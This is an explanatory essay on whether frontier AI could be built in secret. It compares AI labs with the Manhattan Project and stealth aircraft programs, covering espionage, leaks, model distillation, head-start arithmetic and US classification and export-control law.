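# Whether frontier AI could be developed in secret, as nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft were

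## What it means to develop a technology in secret

Developing a technology in secret means building it while keeping rivals from learning enough to copy it, counter it or speed up their own version. Governments have done this many times. The two best-known cases are nuclear weapons, which the United States first built during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, and stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. In both cases a government paid for the work, decided who could know about it and did much of it in remote places.

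Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has developed differently. Private companies build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. They sell access to it, hire from one another and publish part of their research. Whether a government or company could still build the most capable system without rivals finding out matters to officials who would like to do so and to people who worry that someone else will.

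### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

Much of the current debate goes back to recommendation 1 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that at least equal humans in all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the project's supplies to have a "DX" rating, which puts defense orders ahead of others. Neither measure concerns secrecy, and the recommendation does not mention classification, the government's legal power to restrict information to approved people.

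In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected its last stage to take place in a SCIF, a facility that the government has approved for handling classified information. In a passage that Axios reproduced in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that without stronger barriers around the research, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

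Officials have since adopted the Manhattan Project's name more readily than its secrecy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison ubiquitous and cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Berg and Ho (2025), writing for the research institute Epoch AI in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, define such a project by three features: the government starts it, it pools private computing power, and its spending reaches the share of national output that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. They leave the degree of secrecy open.

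The nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission of November 2025. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it unites 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to science. US officials likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). But the program is run openly. The Department of Energy picked the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications and announced them in July 2026, with 342 institutions taking part.

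The locked-down state project has not appeared. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the forecasts as of 21 May 2026 and found no merger of laboratories and no use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry, for such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed. The commission did not repeat its call in the public part of the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). It put one recommendation on technology competition with China in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether that recommendation covers AI.

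The US government has instead increased its control over companies it does not own. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), the leading developers agreed at the White House in September to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories. That agreement increases the number of people who know what happens inside them.

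President Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" with 120 days to report, using the name his administration had adopted for AI in an order of 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government. In November the Justice Department added a task force to keep foreign actors from compromising American AI (Novak, *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*). These are defenses against theft and misuse, and a government can pursue them without hiding any program. Congress may yet change course after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but as of 1 December it was unclear what their AI policy would be, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US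 Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Five things a program can hide

A program can hide its existence, its scale, its methods, its product, and the product's performance and use. Programs often keep some of these secret while others become known.

Rivals can infer that a secret project exists while knowing little else about it. In 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presumed that China is racing to build quantum computers able to break encryption, and that it is probably concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts. If the presumption is right, China has kept most details of this work secret, but not its existence.

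Scale covers money, staff and, in AI, compute, which is the computing power, in specialized chips, that developers use to train and run models. Outsiders can often estimate scale without learning the recipe. Berg and Ho work with figures of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, and about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, a later model from Elon Musk's xAI. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip.) The second figure is about 19 times the first, which gives a good idea of how fast spending has grown, but nobody could rebuild either model from these figures.

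Methods are the ideas, designs and know-how behind a technology. A developer can keep them secret even after giving the product away. Anyone can download a finished open-weight model, for example, but the developer may not have published the training data or the training procedure.

The product is the bomb, the aircraft or, in AI, the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A developer can guard this file perfectly and still lose some of its value through distillation, in which another developer trains a model to imitate the first one from its outputs, without needing the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report published in November, that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. Some Chinese developers gathered the outputs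 through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to the summary of the report in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The two chairmen behind the report also want Chinese models out of federal systems, so their claim about how much of China's progress depends on American models deserves some caution.

Performance is how well a product works, and use is what its owner does with it. AI companies often publicize a model's performance but withhold the model. Townhall, for example, credits unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Conversely, anyone can inspect Chinese open-weight models, but the House Homeland Security Committee found much of their use in the American economy hard to track.

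### How a company makes a frontier model

If a company wants to keep a new model's existence secret, the secrecy begins on the day it decides to build the model. Researchers start by proposing changes to a model's design or to the way it learns, and test them in small experiments. They also gather very large amounts of text, code and images, plus examples that hired workers have written or labeled. These ideas and data make up most of the methods behind a model. Outside companies already handle some of this work, and Yeni Şafak reports that American data-labeling firms supply Chinese developers too.

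In the training run that follows, the company spreads the model across many thousands of chips, feeds it the data, and has it predict the next piece of text again and again. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. This goes on for weeks or months, and it creates the secret of scale because it requires the chips, the buildings and the electricity. A national project of the size that Berg and Ho consider would need more power than New York City uses on average. Before the full run, companies do scaling experiments and what engineers call derisking runs, which are smaller rehearsals to find out what breaks. Berg and Ho suspect this is part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 needed more time and human effort than expected.

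The training run produces the model's weights, and from then on the product exists in a form that a thief could steal. At this stage the model is good at continuing text and not much else. Further training turns it into an assistant or an agent that can work through a task. This includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller, specialized set of data, and practice on problems where software or people score the answers. This stage adds to the company's methods and changes the product, and testing along the way gives the company its first solid knowledge of the model's performance.

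Finally, the company releases the model or keeps it for internal use. Most leading American developers let customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers, which keeps the weights private but makes the model's performance public. Publishing the weights reveals the model itself as well. If the company uses the model only for its own research, it can in principle keep the model's performance and use secret for as long as its staff stay quiet.

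### How long a secret has to last

No sizable program stays secret forever, and it does not need to. Secrecy succeeds if it lasts until the owner has used the head start, which is the time between the owner gaining a capability and a rival matching it.

A little arithmetic makes the condition clearer. Count months from the day the owner has the capability. Let *u* be the time the owner needs to use it, *d* the month in which a rival learns enough to act, and *c* the time the rival then needs to catch up. Let *r* be the month in which the rival would have got there on its own, without learning anything. The head start *H* is then

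H = min(r, d + c)

and the owner succeeds if H is at least u.

Suppose the owner needs a six-month lead. If a rival needs nine months to catch up after a leak, the secret can leak the day the owner finishes and the owner still has three months to spare. If catching up takes two months, the secret has to hold for four. A leak during development counts as a negative *d*. If the methods leak four months before the owner finishes, a rival that needs nine months catches up five months after the owner finishes, one month too early. If the rival would get there independently at that same point, perfect secrecy doesn't help.

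The catch-up time, *c*, depends heavily on which secret has leaked. A rival that learns only that a program exists knows that someone thinks the goal is worth the money, but must discover the rest. A rival that has the methods still needs the chips, the rehearsals and a full training run, which Berg and Ho assume takes 100 days. A rival with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model, so *c* falls almost to zero. With distillation, *c* is somewhere in between, and the copy may be worse than the original.

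The owner's purpose determines *u*. The United States used its head start in nuclear weapons openly, in August 1945. A company that sells access to a model uses its head start by announcing the model, deliberately revealing that it exists and how well it performs. A military that wanted a model to search for flaws in a rival's software would need to keep both secret, perhaps for years.

### The argument

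People who doubt that anyone could build frontier AI in secret tend to reason along these lines:

1. Nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft stayed secret because the state owned the programs, the law classified the information, the sites were isolated and few people knew.
2. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions.
3. Without them, a program becomes known before its owner has used the head start.
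4. So nobody can develop frontier AI in secret.

This may turn out mostly right, but the historical claim combines two: that the programs stayed secret, and that those four conditions were the reason. People still call the Manhattan Project a triumph of secrecy even though Soviet spies carried bomb designs out of it, so "stayed secret" has to mean that some of the five secrets were kept for some time.

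Even if four conditions together were enough to keep past programs secret, it does not follow that a program without them must fail to stay secret. Something else might protect it, such as a method that only a small team understands or weights that never leave a few well-guarded machines.

Even if frontier AI now meets none of the conditions, governments could change that, and Aschenbrenner forecasts that the United States will. The 18 days in June 2026 fell well short of state ownership, but they show how far a government can intervene in a private laboratory when it wants to.

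The weakest step is probably the inference that a program's head start is used up once the program is known. A program can become known early and keep its head start if the leak leaves a rival with most of the work still to do. For example, a satellite photograph of a data center under construction shows that it exists and gives some idea of its scale. But the photograph gives a rival little help with the methods and none with the weights, the two secrets that would most shorten the time it needs to catch up.

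## What the nuclear and stealth programs hid, and what leaked

Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, wanted to keep it secret from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. The stealth program began in 1974, and its main rival was the Soviet Union, whose radars the new aircraft had to get past. Whether these programs "stayed secret" depends a good deal on which rival and which of the five secrets one means.

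### A workforce of half a million

The Manhattan Project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced bomb-grade uranium. Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, the other bomb material. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs.

The Manhattan Project was one of the largest industrial efforts of its time. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that 125,310 people were working on it at the peak in June 1944. The project hired about 610,000 people in total by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them started before the war ended. His estimate assumes an average turnover, and the project may have hired some people twice. Still, roughly one American in 250 worked on the bomb.

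High turnover made secrecy harder. At Hanford, construction crews lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month. People left because of illness, bad living conditions or other jobs, and they took what they knew with them. Groves could not hope to watch hundreds of thousands of former employees, so it was important that they knew little.

Most Manhattan Project workers had little to tell because they did not know what their work was for, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many found out only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Groves achieved this mainly through compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information the job required. Henry Smyth, a physicist, joked that because he ran two of the project's divisions, the rules did not allow him to talk to himself.

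Los Alamos was a partial exception. Groves at first planned to run it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they had to be able to talk freely to one another, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes the policy Oppenheimer then wrote as an attempt at a middle ground. The laboratory employed a couple of thousand people at most, under 2 percent of the project's peak workforce, and most of the town's residents did not know its final goal. Some scientists elsewhere, notably in Chicago and Berkeley, were also informed, but the people who could have described the whole weapon were a very small part of the half million.

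Every worker on the Manhattan Project, including construction workers, signed a pledge of silence. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and security officers questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he sent his wife, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By the end of the war Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents and Hanford 50,000, and neither town appeared on maps, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. Leaving a town off the map could hide it in the 1940s because no satellite could photograph it. By the 1980s, American satellites had reportedly spotted a single parked Soviet aircraft that some analysts took for a stealth prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted*.

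### How word of the bomb got out

None of this kept the project's existence from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence first heard that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army created the organization that gave the Manhattan Project its name. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* names John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who knew of the discussions, as the likely source.

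Physicists had known since the discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin that a bomb might be possible. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission from Britain and the United States had suddenly stopped appearing. He concluded, without any spying, that the research was important enough to hide, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

Germany and Japan learned much less. Rumors reached both countries, and German physicists suspected that Britain, the United States or both had a bomb project. But neither country got a spy into the project, and the Department of Energy considers the effort to keep it secret from them a success.

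Information about the atomic bomb project leaked often inside the United States. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) quotes the project's declassified history. By the Army's count, classified information reached unauthorized people in more than 1,500 cases, most of them apparently accidental. Agents also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage. In 1943 they investigated several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Their shared source turned out to be a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

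The press was a greater danger. Newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code. The government circulated lists of forbidden topics but could do little more than rebuke editors who ignored them. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico by John Raper, a columnist who had been there on vacation. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article and explains why it would have interested a spy. Raper named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, guessed the size of the town, described how workers passed unfinished pieces from one to the next, and reported that people had heard huge explosions. He also repeated a rumor about a beam that could stop the engines of German planes.

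Groves stopped *Time* magazine from following up the story and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with the article. Wellerstein thinks luck had a lot to do with this, since an enemy could have found a great deal of the information, and the Soviet Union did piece it together.

### What Soviet agents carried out

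Soviet intelligence later obtained the methods, a far more valuable secret. The hardest part of the design was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium hard and evenly enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The British physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on it in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. He gave a courier sketches of Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, according to *Spies*, a short history of espionage at the laboratory. A second physicist, Theodore Hall, approached Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His material was thinner than Fuchs's, but it let the Soviets check one spy's information against the other's.

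David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on implosion, sent information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Some writers have called Seborer the most harmful of the four, but the laboratory's historians Carr and McGehee (2021) reject that claim in *The fourth atomic spy*, based on the laboratory's documents.

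The spies Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew about the other two. Most of the project's spies volunteered, and most spied out of political conviction. This made them hard to catch, since there was often no recruiter to follow and no bribe to trace. The project did foil several Soviet approaches to scientists in Berkeley and Chicago, and it dismissed suspects or had them drafted and posted away from secret work.

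These successes may have misled officials about how well they were keeping secrets. In 1944 the Army's historians wrote in the project's internal history that prompt investigation had in each case prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. By then, Soviet agents already had documents on how to enrich uranium, and Fuchs had been spying for more than two years. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found the historians' claim on a page that the government had left out of its earlier release by mistake.

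### The Smyth Report and the Soviet test

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a book about how it had built the bomb. Henry Smyth had written it at Groves's request. Scientists wanted citizens to understand the new weapon, and Groves wanted a clear limit on what people in the project could say in public. He let Smyth explain which methods of producing uranium and plutonium had worked, because he expected newspapers to figure that out anyway, but he held back the engineering details.

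Critics at the time thought the opposite, because a country starting from nothing gains most from learning which methods work and will work out the details along the way. The Soviet Union quickly translated the report, and the translators read it closely. The first edition had a sentence about a side effect of fission that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. Manhattan Project officials had the sentence removed from the second edition, but it appears in the Russian version. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that someone had compared the editions and that the government had to treat the information as no longer secret.

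American physicists outside the project could also work out much of what was withheld. A group at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and wrote a book from their notes, according to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly. Security concerns delayed publication from 1946 to 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion. The Soviet Union had already had Fuchs's sketches for years, so the omission mostly kept the secret from Americans.

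The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Its design was virtually identical to that of the device the United States had detonated in the Trinity test in July 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Such estimates are uncertain, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium ore and build an industry to process it. According to estimates Wellerstein has seen, the effort may have taken about 600,000 people, whose work stolen drawings could not replace.

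In the previous section's terms, the American head start *H* was 49 months, the time from Trinity to the first Soviet test. If the spies saved the Soviet Union 12 to 18 months, *H* would otherwise have been 61 to 67 months. The United States needed a head start of less than one month to use the bomb in the war, though the program failed if its purpose was a lasting monopoly. Soviet agents had the methods before the first bomb existed, which makes *d* negative, but the wartime head start was never in danger because the Soviet Union needed so long to build the plants.

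The United States revealed the bomb's performance and use when it destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tried but failed to keep its own test secret. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that another country can collect thousands of miles away, and the United States had begun looking for it. According to Physics Today, the Soviet test might have remained secret if that long-range detection system had not been ready in time.

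### Stealth: an open secret with a hidden airplane

A stealth aircraft reflects very little radar energy back to the radar. Engineers express how much an object reflects as its radar cross-section, σ, which they measure in square meters. The range *R* at which a given radar can detect an object depends on the fourth root of that figure:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Stealth is difficult because detection range shrinks much more slowly than radar cross-section. The aerospace historian Peter Westwick (2021) explains in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the program set out to cut the detection range by a factor of 10, so it had to cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Most of the reduction came from the aircraft's shape, and some of the rest came from materials that absorb radar. Two private companies developed the aircraft. Lockheed built a prototype called Have Blue and then the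 F-117, a small attack aircraft. Northrop built Tacit Blue, a one-off test aircraft for battlefield surveillance, and later the B-2 bomber.

The Pentagon gave up the secret in stages. Most of the dates below come from Westwick.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start the program at Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy |
| 1975 | Soviet analysts learn of it from the American trade press |
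| 1976 | The Pentagon makes it a special access program, which limits knowledge of it more tightly than ordinary secrecy levels do |
| 1980 | Defense Secretary Harold Brown announces that stealth technology exists |
| 1981 | The F-117 flies for the first time |
| 1983 | The Air Force deploys the F-117 |
| Late 1985 | The United States tells Britain about the F-117 |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon discloses the F-117, and Northrop shows the B-2 to invited guests |
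| 1996 | The Air Force unveils Tacit Blue |

The Soviet Union was therefore unaware of the program for about a year. Its analysts could then learn of it without spies, by reading magazines such as *Aviation Week*. A ten-page CIA memo, *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), later examined what else they had learned this way. The reporter Bill Sweetman wrote 40 percent of the Western press reports that Soviet writers on stealth cited, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. According to the memo, the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and had begun one of their own.

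Outsiders could also see roughly how big the effort was. The Wall Street Journal's *Shadowy Spending* (1985) compared secret military spending to a black hole, visible mostly by its effects. One of these was Lockheed's workforce of about 7,000 in Burbank, California, working on something the company would not discuss. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, an article from before the F-117's disclosure, put the number of hidden Lockheed fighters at 50 or more and the price at $40 million to $50 million each, though financial analysts later guessed twice as much. An F-117 crashed in Bakersfield, California, in July 1986, killing its pilot, and another crashed the next year. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that a lawsuit revealed further details, after Lockheed workers sued the company claiming radar-absorbing materials had endangered their health.

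But the press could not find out how well the aircraft worked. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square meters to a millionth of a square meter. By the formula above, an analyst who believed the first figure would expect a radar to detect the bomber about 47 times farther away than one who believed the second. Estimates that far apart were of little use to a Soviet officer planning air defenses. According to Westwick, the CIA did not entirely mind such stories, since they mixed fact with fantasy. Some of the confusion may have been deliberate. *Aviation Week* reported in 1986 that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a disinformation program that covered the stealth fighter and bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

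When the Pentagon showed its stealth aircraft, it hid the details a rival engineer would have wanted to see. The first photograph of the F-117 was grainy and blurred. At the B-2's rollout, guests stood almost 200 feet away and could not see the back of the aircraft, where the designers had hidden the engines' heat and reduced the radar reflection, according to Air Force Magazine (1989). Tacit Blue stayed secret longest. Only one was built and it never went into service, so there was less to notice. It was as hard to detect as the F-117 and had curved surfaces of a kind that the B-2 and later aircraft also use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

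### The open theory and the closed workshop

Some of the most important theory behind stealth came from Moscow. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, filled gaps in the existing theory of how radar waves scatter off objects. He published his work in Russian in the 1960s as "Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction", according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. The US Air Force had it translated as part of a general program for Soviet technical literature. Northrop's engineers in particular saw it as a breakthrough and used it in their design work. Ufimtsev was also reading unclassified American papers on the same subject.

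The Soviet Union did not catch up quickly in stealth, even though it had the theory, the theory's author and many press reports. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* judged that Soviet researchers understood the theory about as well as the Americans did, but that their practical results did not compare with the best American work.

Westwick's account suggests why. The US military had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, at universities and on test ranges sensitive enough to measure very faint reflections. Lockheed and Northrop had developed their own computer programs to calculate how a given shape would reflect radar. The aircraft were also hard to build. The F-117's flat panels and the B-2's complicated curves had to fit together with unprecedented accuracy, and some radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. One Lockheed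 manager compared them to living things. Kelly Johnson, who had founded Lockheed's secret development division, the Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not have copied its SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. Johnson had reason to exaggerate his workshop's skill, but other countries have had similar trouble with stealth.

The Soviet Union knew of the stealth program in 1975. F-117s bombed Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War in January 1991, and Iraq did not shoot down a single stealth aircraft during the war. If the Soviet Union still had nothing comparable by then, the catch-up time *c* was at least 15 years, counting from the leak about the program's existence. That figure does not measure difficulty alone, because Soviet leaders may have wanted stealth less than American leaders did. The country also broke up at the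 end of 1991, so nobody will know how long it would have needed.

### What the secrecy cost and what it bought

Security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. Clearing one employee for highly classified work could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks or months, during which the company paid the person but could not use them on the program. Guarding buildings, documents and computers added to the cost. Westwick's 15 percent excludes the time engineers lost because they could not talk to each other. Classification also separated the B-2's design offices from the shop floor, which was awkward because the program depended on designers hearing from the people who had to build the plane.

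A gap in these barriers contributed to the B-2's design. DARPA and the Air Force kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams strictly apart. Lockheed's designers had considered a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate fuselage or tail, for the competition that produced Tacit Blue. DARPA's managers gave that contract to Northrop, but they found Lockheed's idea interesting and dropped hints about it to Northrop's team. Northrop chose another shape for Tacit Blue and later used a flying wing for the B-2. Without those hints, Northrop might not have thought of it.

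Secrecy also freed managers from outside interference. Lockheed had the prototype in the air 20 months after signing the contract, and the F-117 took 31 months. Westwick credits much of this speed to the absence of auditors and procurement officers. Using existing parts also helped. *The Black Jet*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the F-117 used a navigation system from the B-52, a standard ejection seat and brakes of a type found on a business jet. Groves had enjoyed similar freedom from interference earlier. As long as the White House backed him, he could choose sites and spend money with little regard for ordinary politics.

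The same freedom meant that hardly anyone could check the program. The Pentagon briefed a few members of Congress on the key defense committees, who then had to persuade their colleagues to approve money for something they could not describe. Most members did not know the stealth budgets, or that the aircraft existed. Congress did not seriously question the B-2 until the mid-1980s, when its costs had grown too large to overlook.

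Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said "there's no deterrence in a black program". This seems right for nuclear weapons, which serve mainly to deter, but it is less clearly right for stealth aircraft. After Brown's announcement in 1980, the Soviet Union knew that the United States was working on aircraft that Soviet radar might not detect. Soviet military theorists concluded that such aircraft, together with precision weapons, would change how wars were fought, and American analysts learned from their writings how important the American program was. The announcement had this effect without revealing the F-117, whose details the United States kept secret so that it could still surprise an enemy.

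Even the surprise did not require keeping the F-117's existence secret. By January 1991 Iraq had had more than two years to learn of the aircraft, but it lacked a way to detect it.

### Which conditions did the work

State ownership seems to have mattered less to secrecy than people usually assume. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on contractors, and private companies designed and built the stealth aircraft. Lockheed put $10 million of its own money into the first prototypes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The government's main advantage was probably that it was the only customer. Stealth had no commercial use, so the companies gained nothing by advertising it.

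Classification had mixed results. Congress gave nuclear information its own legal category, Restricted Data, only after the war. During the war, officials usually reprimanded rule-breakers, told them about the Espionage Act and warned them not to do it again. The Army's historians believed that patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers did more than the law to keep people quiet, as FAS notes. Fuchs and Hall, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had other loyalties. In the stealth program, the Pentagon could not classify theory that was already in print or stop journalists from writing, but it could restrict the designs, measurements and materials, which the Soviet Union seems never to have matched.

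Los Alamos's isolation protected it well against gossip but did little to stop spies, four of whom worked there. The former director of the school that had stood on the site told the Army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some scientific project there, but that people lost interest after a few months without news. Lockheed's Skunk Works, by contrast, was in Burbank, a few miles from downtown Los Angeles.

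The remaining factor is the small number of people who knew. I would expect it to matter most of the four, and it probably did in keeping the secret from Germany and Japan.

The hundreds of thousands of people who worked on the Manhattan Project could give away little because they knew little. But limiting the secrets to a small group didn't protect them from members of that group. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the bomb design to the Soviet Union, knew it because his work required it.

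Secrecy also depended heavily on how good the rival was at spying. The same fences, pledges and censors kept the bomb secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, an ally. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its agents. The Soviet Union had hundreds of Americans willing to help and even better sources in Britain, while neither the American nor the British secret service had a single agent in Moscow during the war.

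Step 1 also leaves out how hard the bomb and stealth aircraft were to build. Soviet physicists had the bomb's design by 1945 but needed four more years to build one. Soviet radar engineers had the theory of stealth before the Americans did but, as far as the CIA could tell, never built anything as good. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel considered what the government should protect in fields where open research and military work overlap. It advised building "high walls around narrow areas" and argued that the United States would get more security from staying ahead than from secrecy.

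## Whether a government could own and classify commercial AI

Private shareholders own the leading American AI companies, which protect most of their methods as trade secrets, not state secrets. The government owned the atomic bomb project and kept its methods as state secrets, and a column in Mint treats this as the decisive difference between the bomb and AI. But ownership and secrecy both depend on law, and existing law already gives the government some power over private laboratories.

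### How nuclear information became secret by law

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists before the United States entered the Second World War, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led an effort among colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb, though no law required them to. Probably the most important of these results, according to Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D*, showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

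Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which declared all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy to be Restricted Data until officials released it, according to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*. The revised act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, declassify whole categories of information. It also allowed private companies to build reactors, and some of those companies had access to secret data.

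Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside the government. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his work. Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the information will be used to do so, and the attorney general can ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

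In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government conceded that much of the material was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. In March the judge, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked publication.

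The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether Congress may make privately discovered information secret from birth.

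Zhang and Henderson argue that the act could already apply to AI. A model that outputs instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. If people can retrieve the information from the weights of an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be secret from birth. For a model on a company's own servers, the problem may be limited to the answers, which the company can filter.

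All this concerns nuclear information. An equivalent for AI would have to define the research it covers, which would be much harder than it was in 1946. The wartime government had paid for most of what was known about building bombs, whereas private companies and universities have paid for most of what is known about training models and have published a good deal of it.

### What existing powers cover

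Presidents set the rules for ordinary classification by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A laboratory's own training methods therefore fall outside the order unless the laboratory develops them for the government, as Lockheed did with its stealth designs. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

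The government can, however, classify what it finds out about a model that a company owns. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI applies to models with a certain level of cyber capability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence inventors who never took its money. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, for up to a year at a time. Inventors can ask for compensation if they comply, but disclosing the invention can lead to loss of the patent and up to two years in prison. The act works through patent applications, so it doesn't reach a training method that a laboratory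 keeps as a trade secret.

Export controls are the strongest power the government has used. The Commerce Department requires licenses to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without public notice. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

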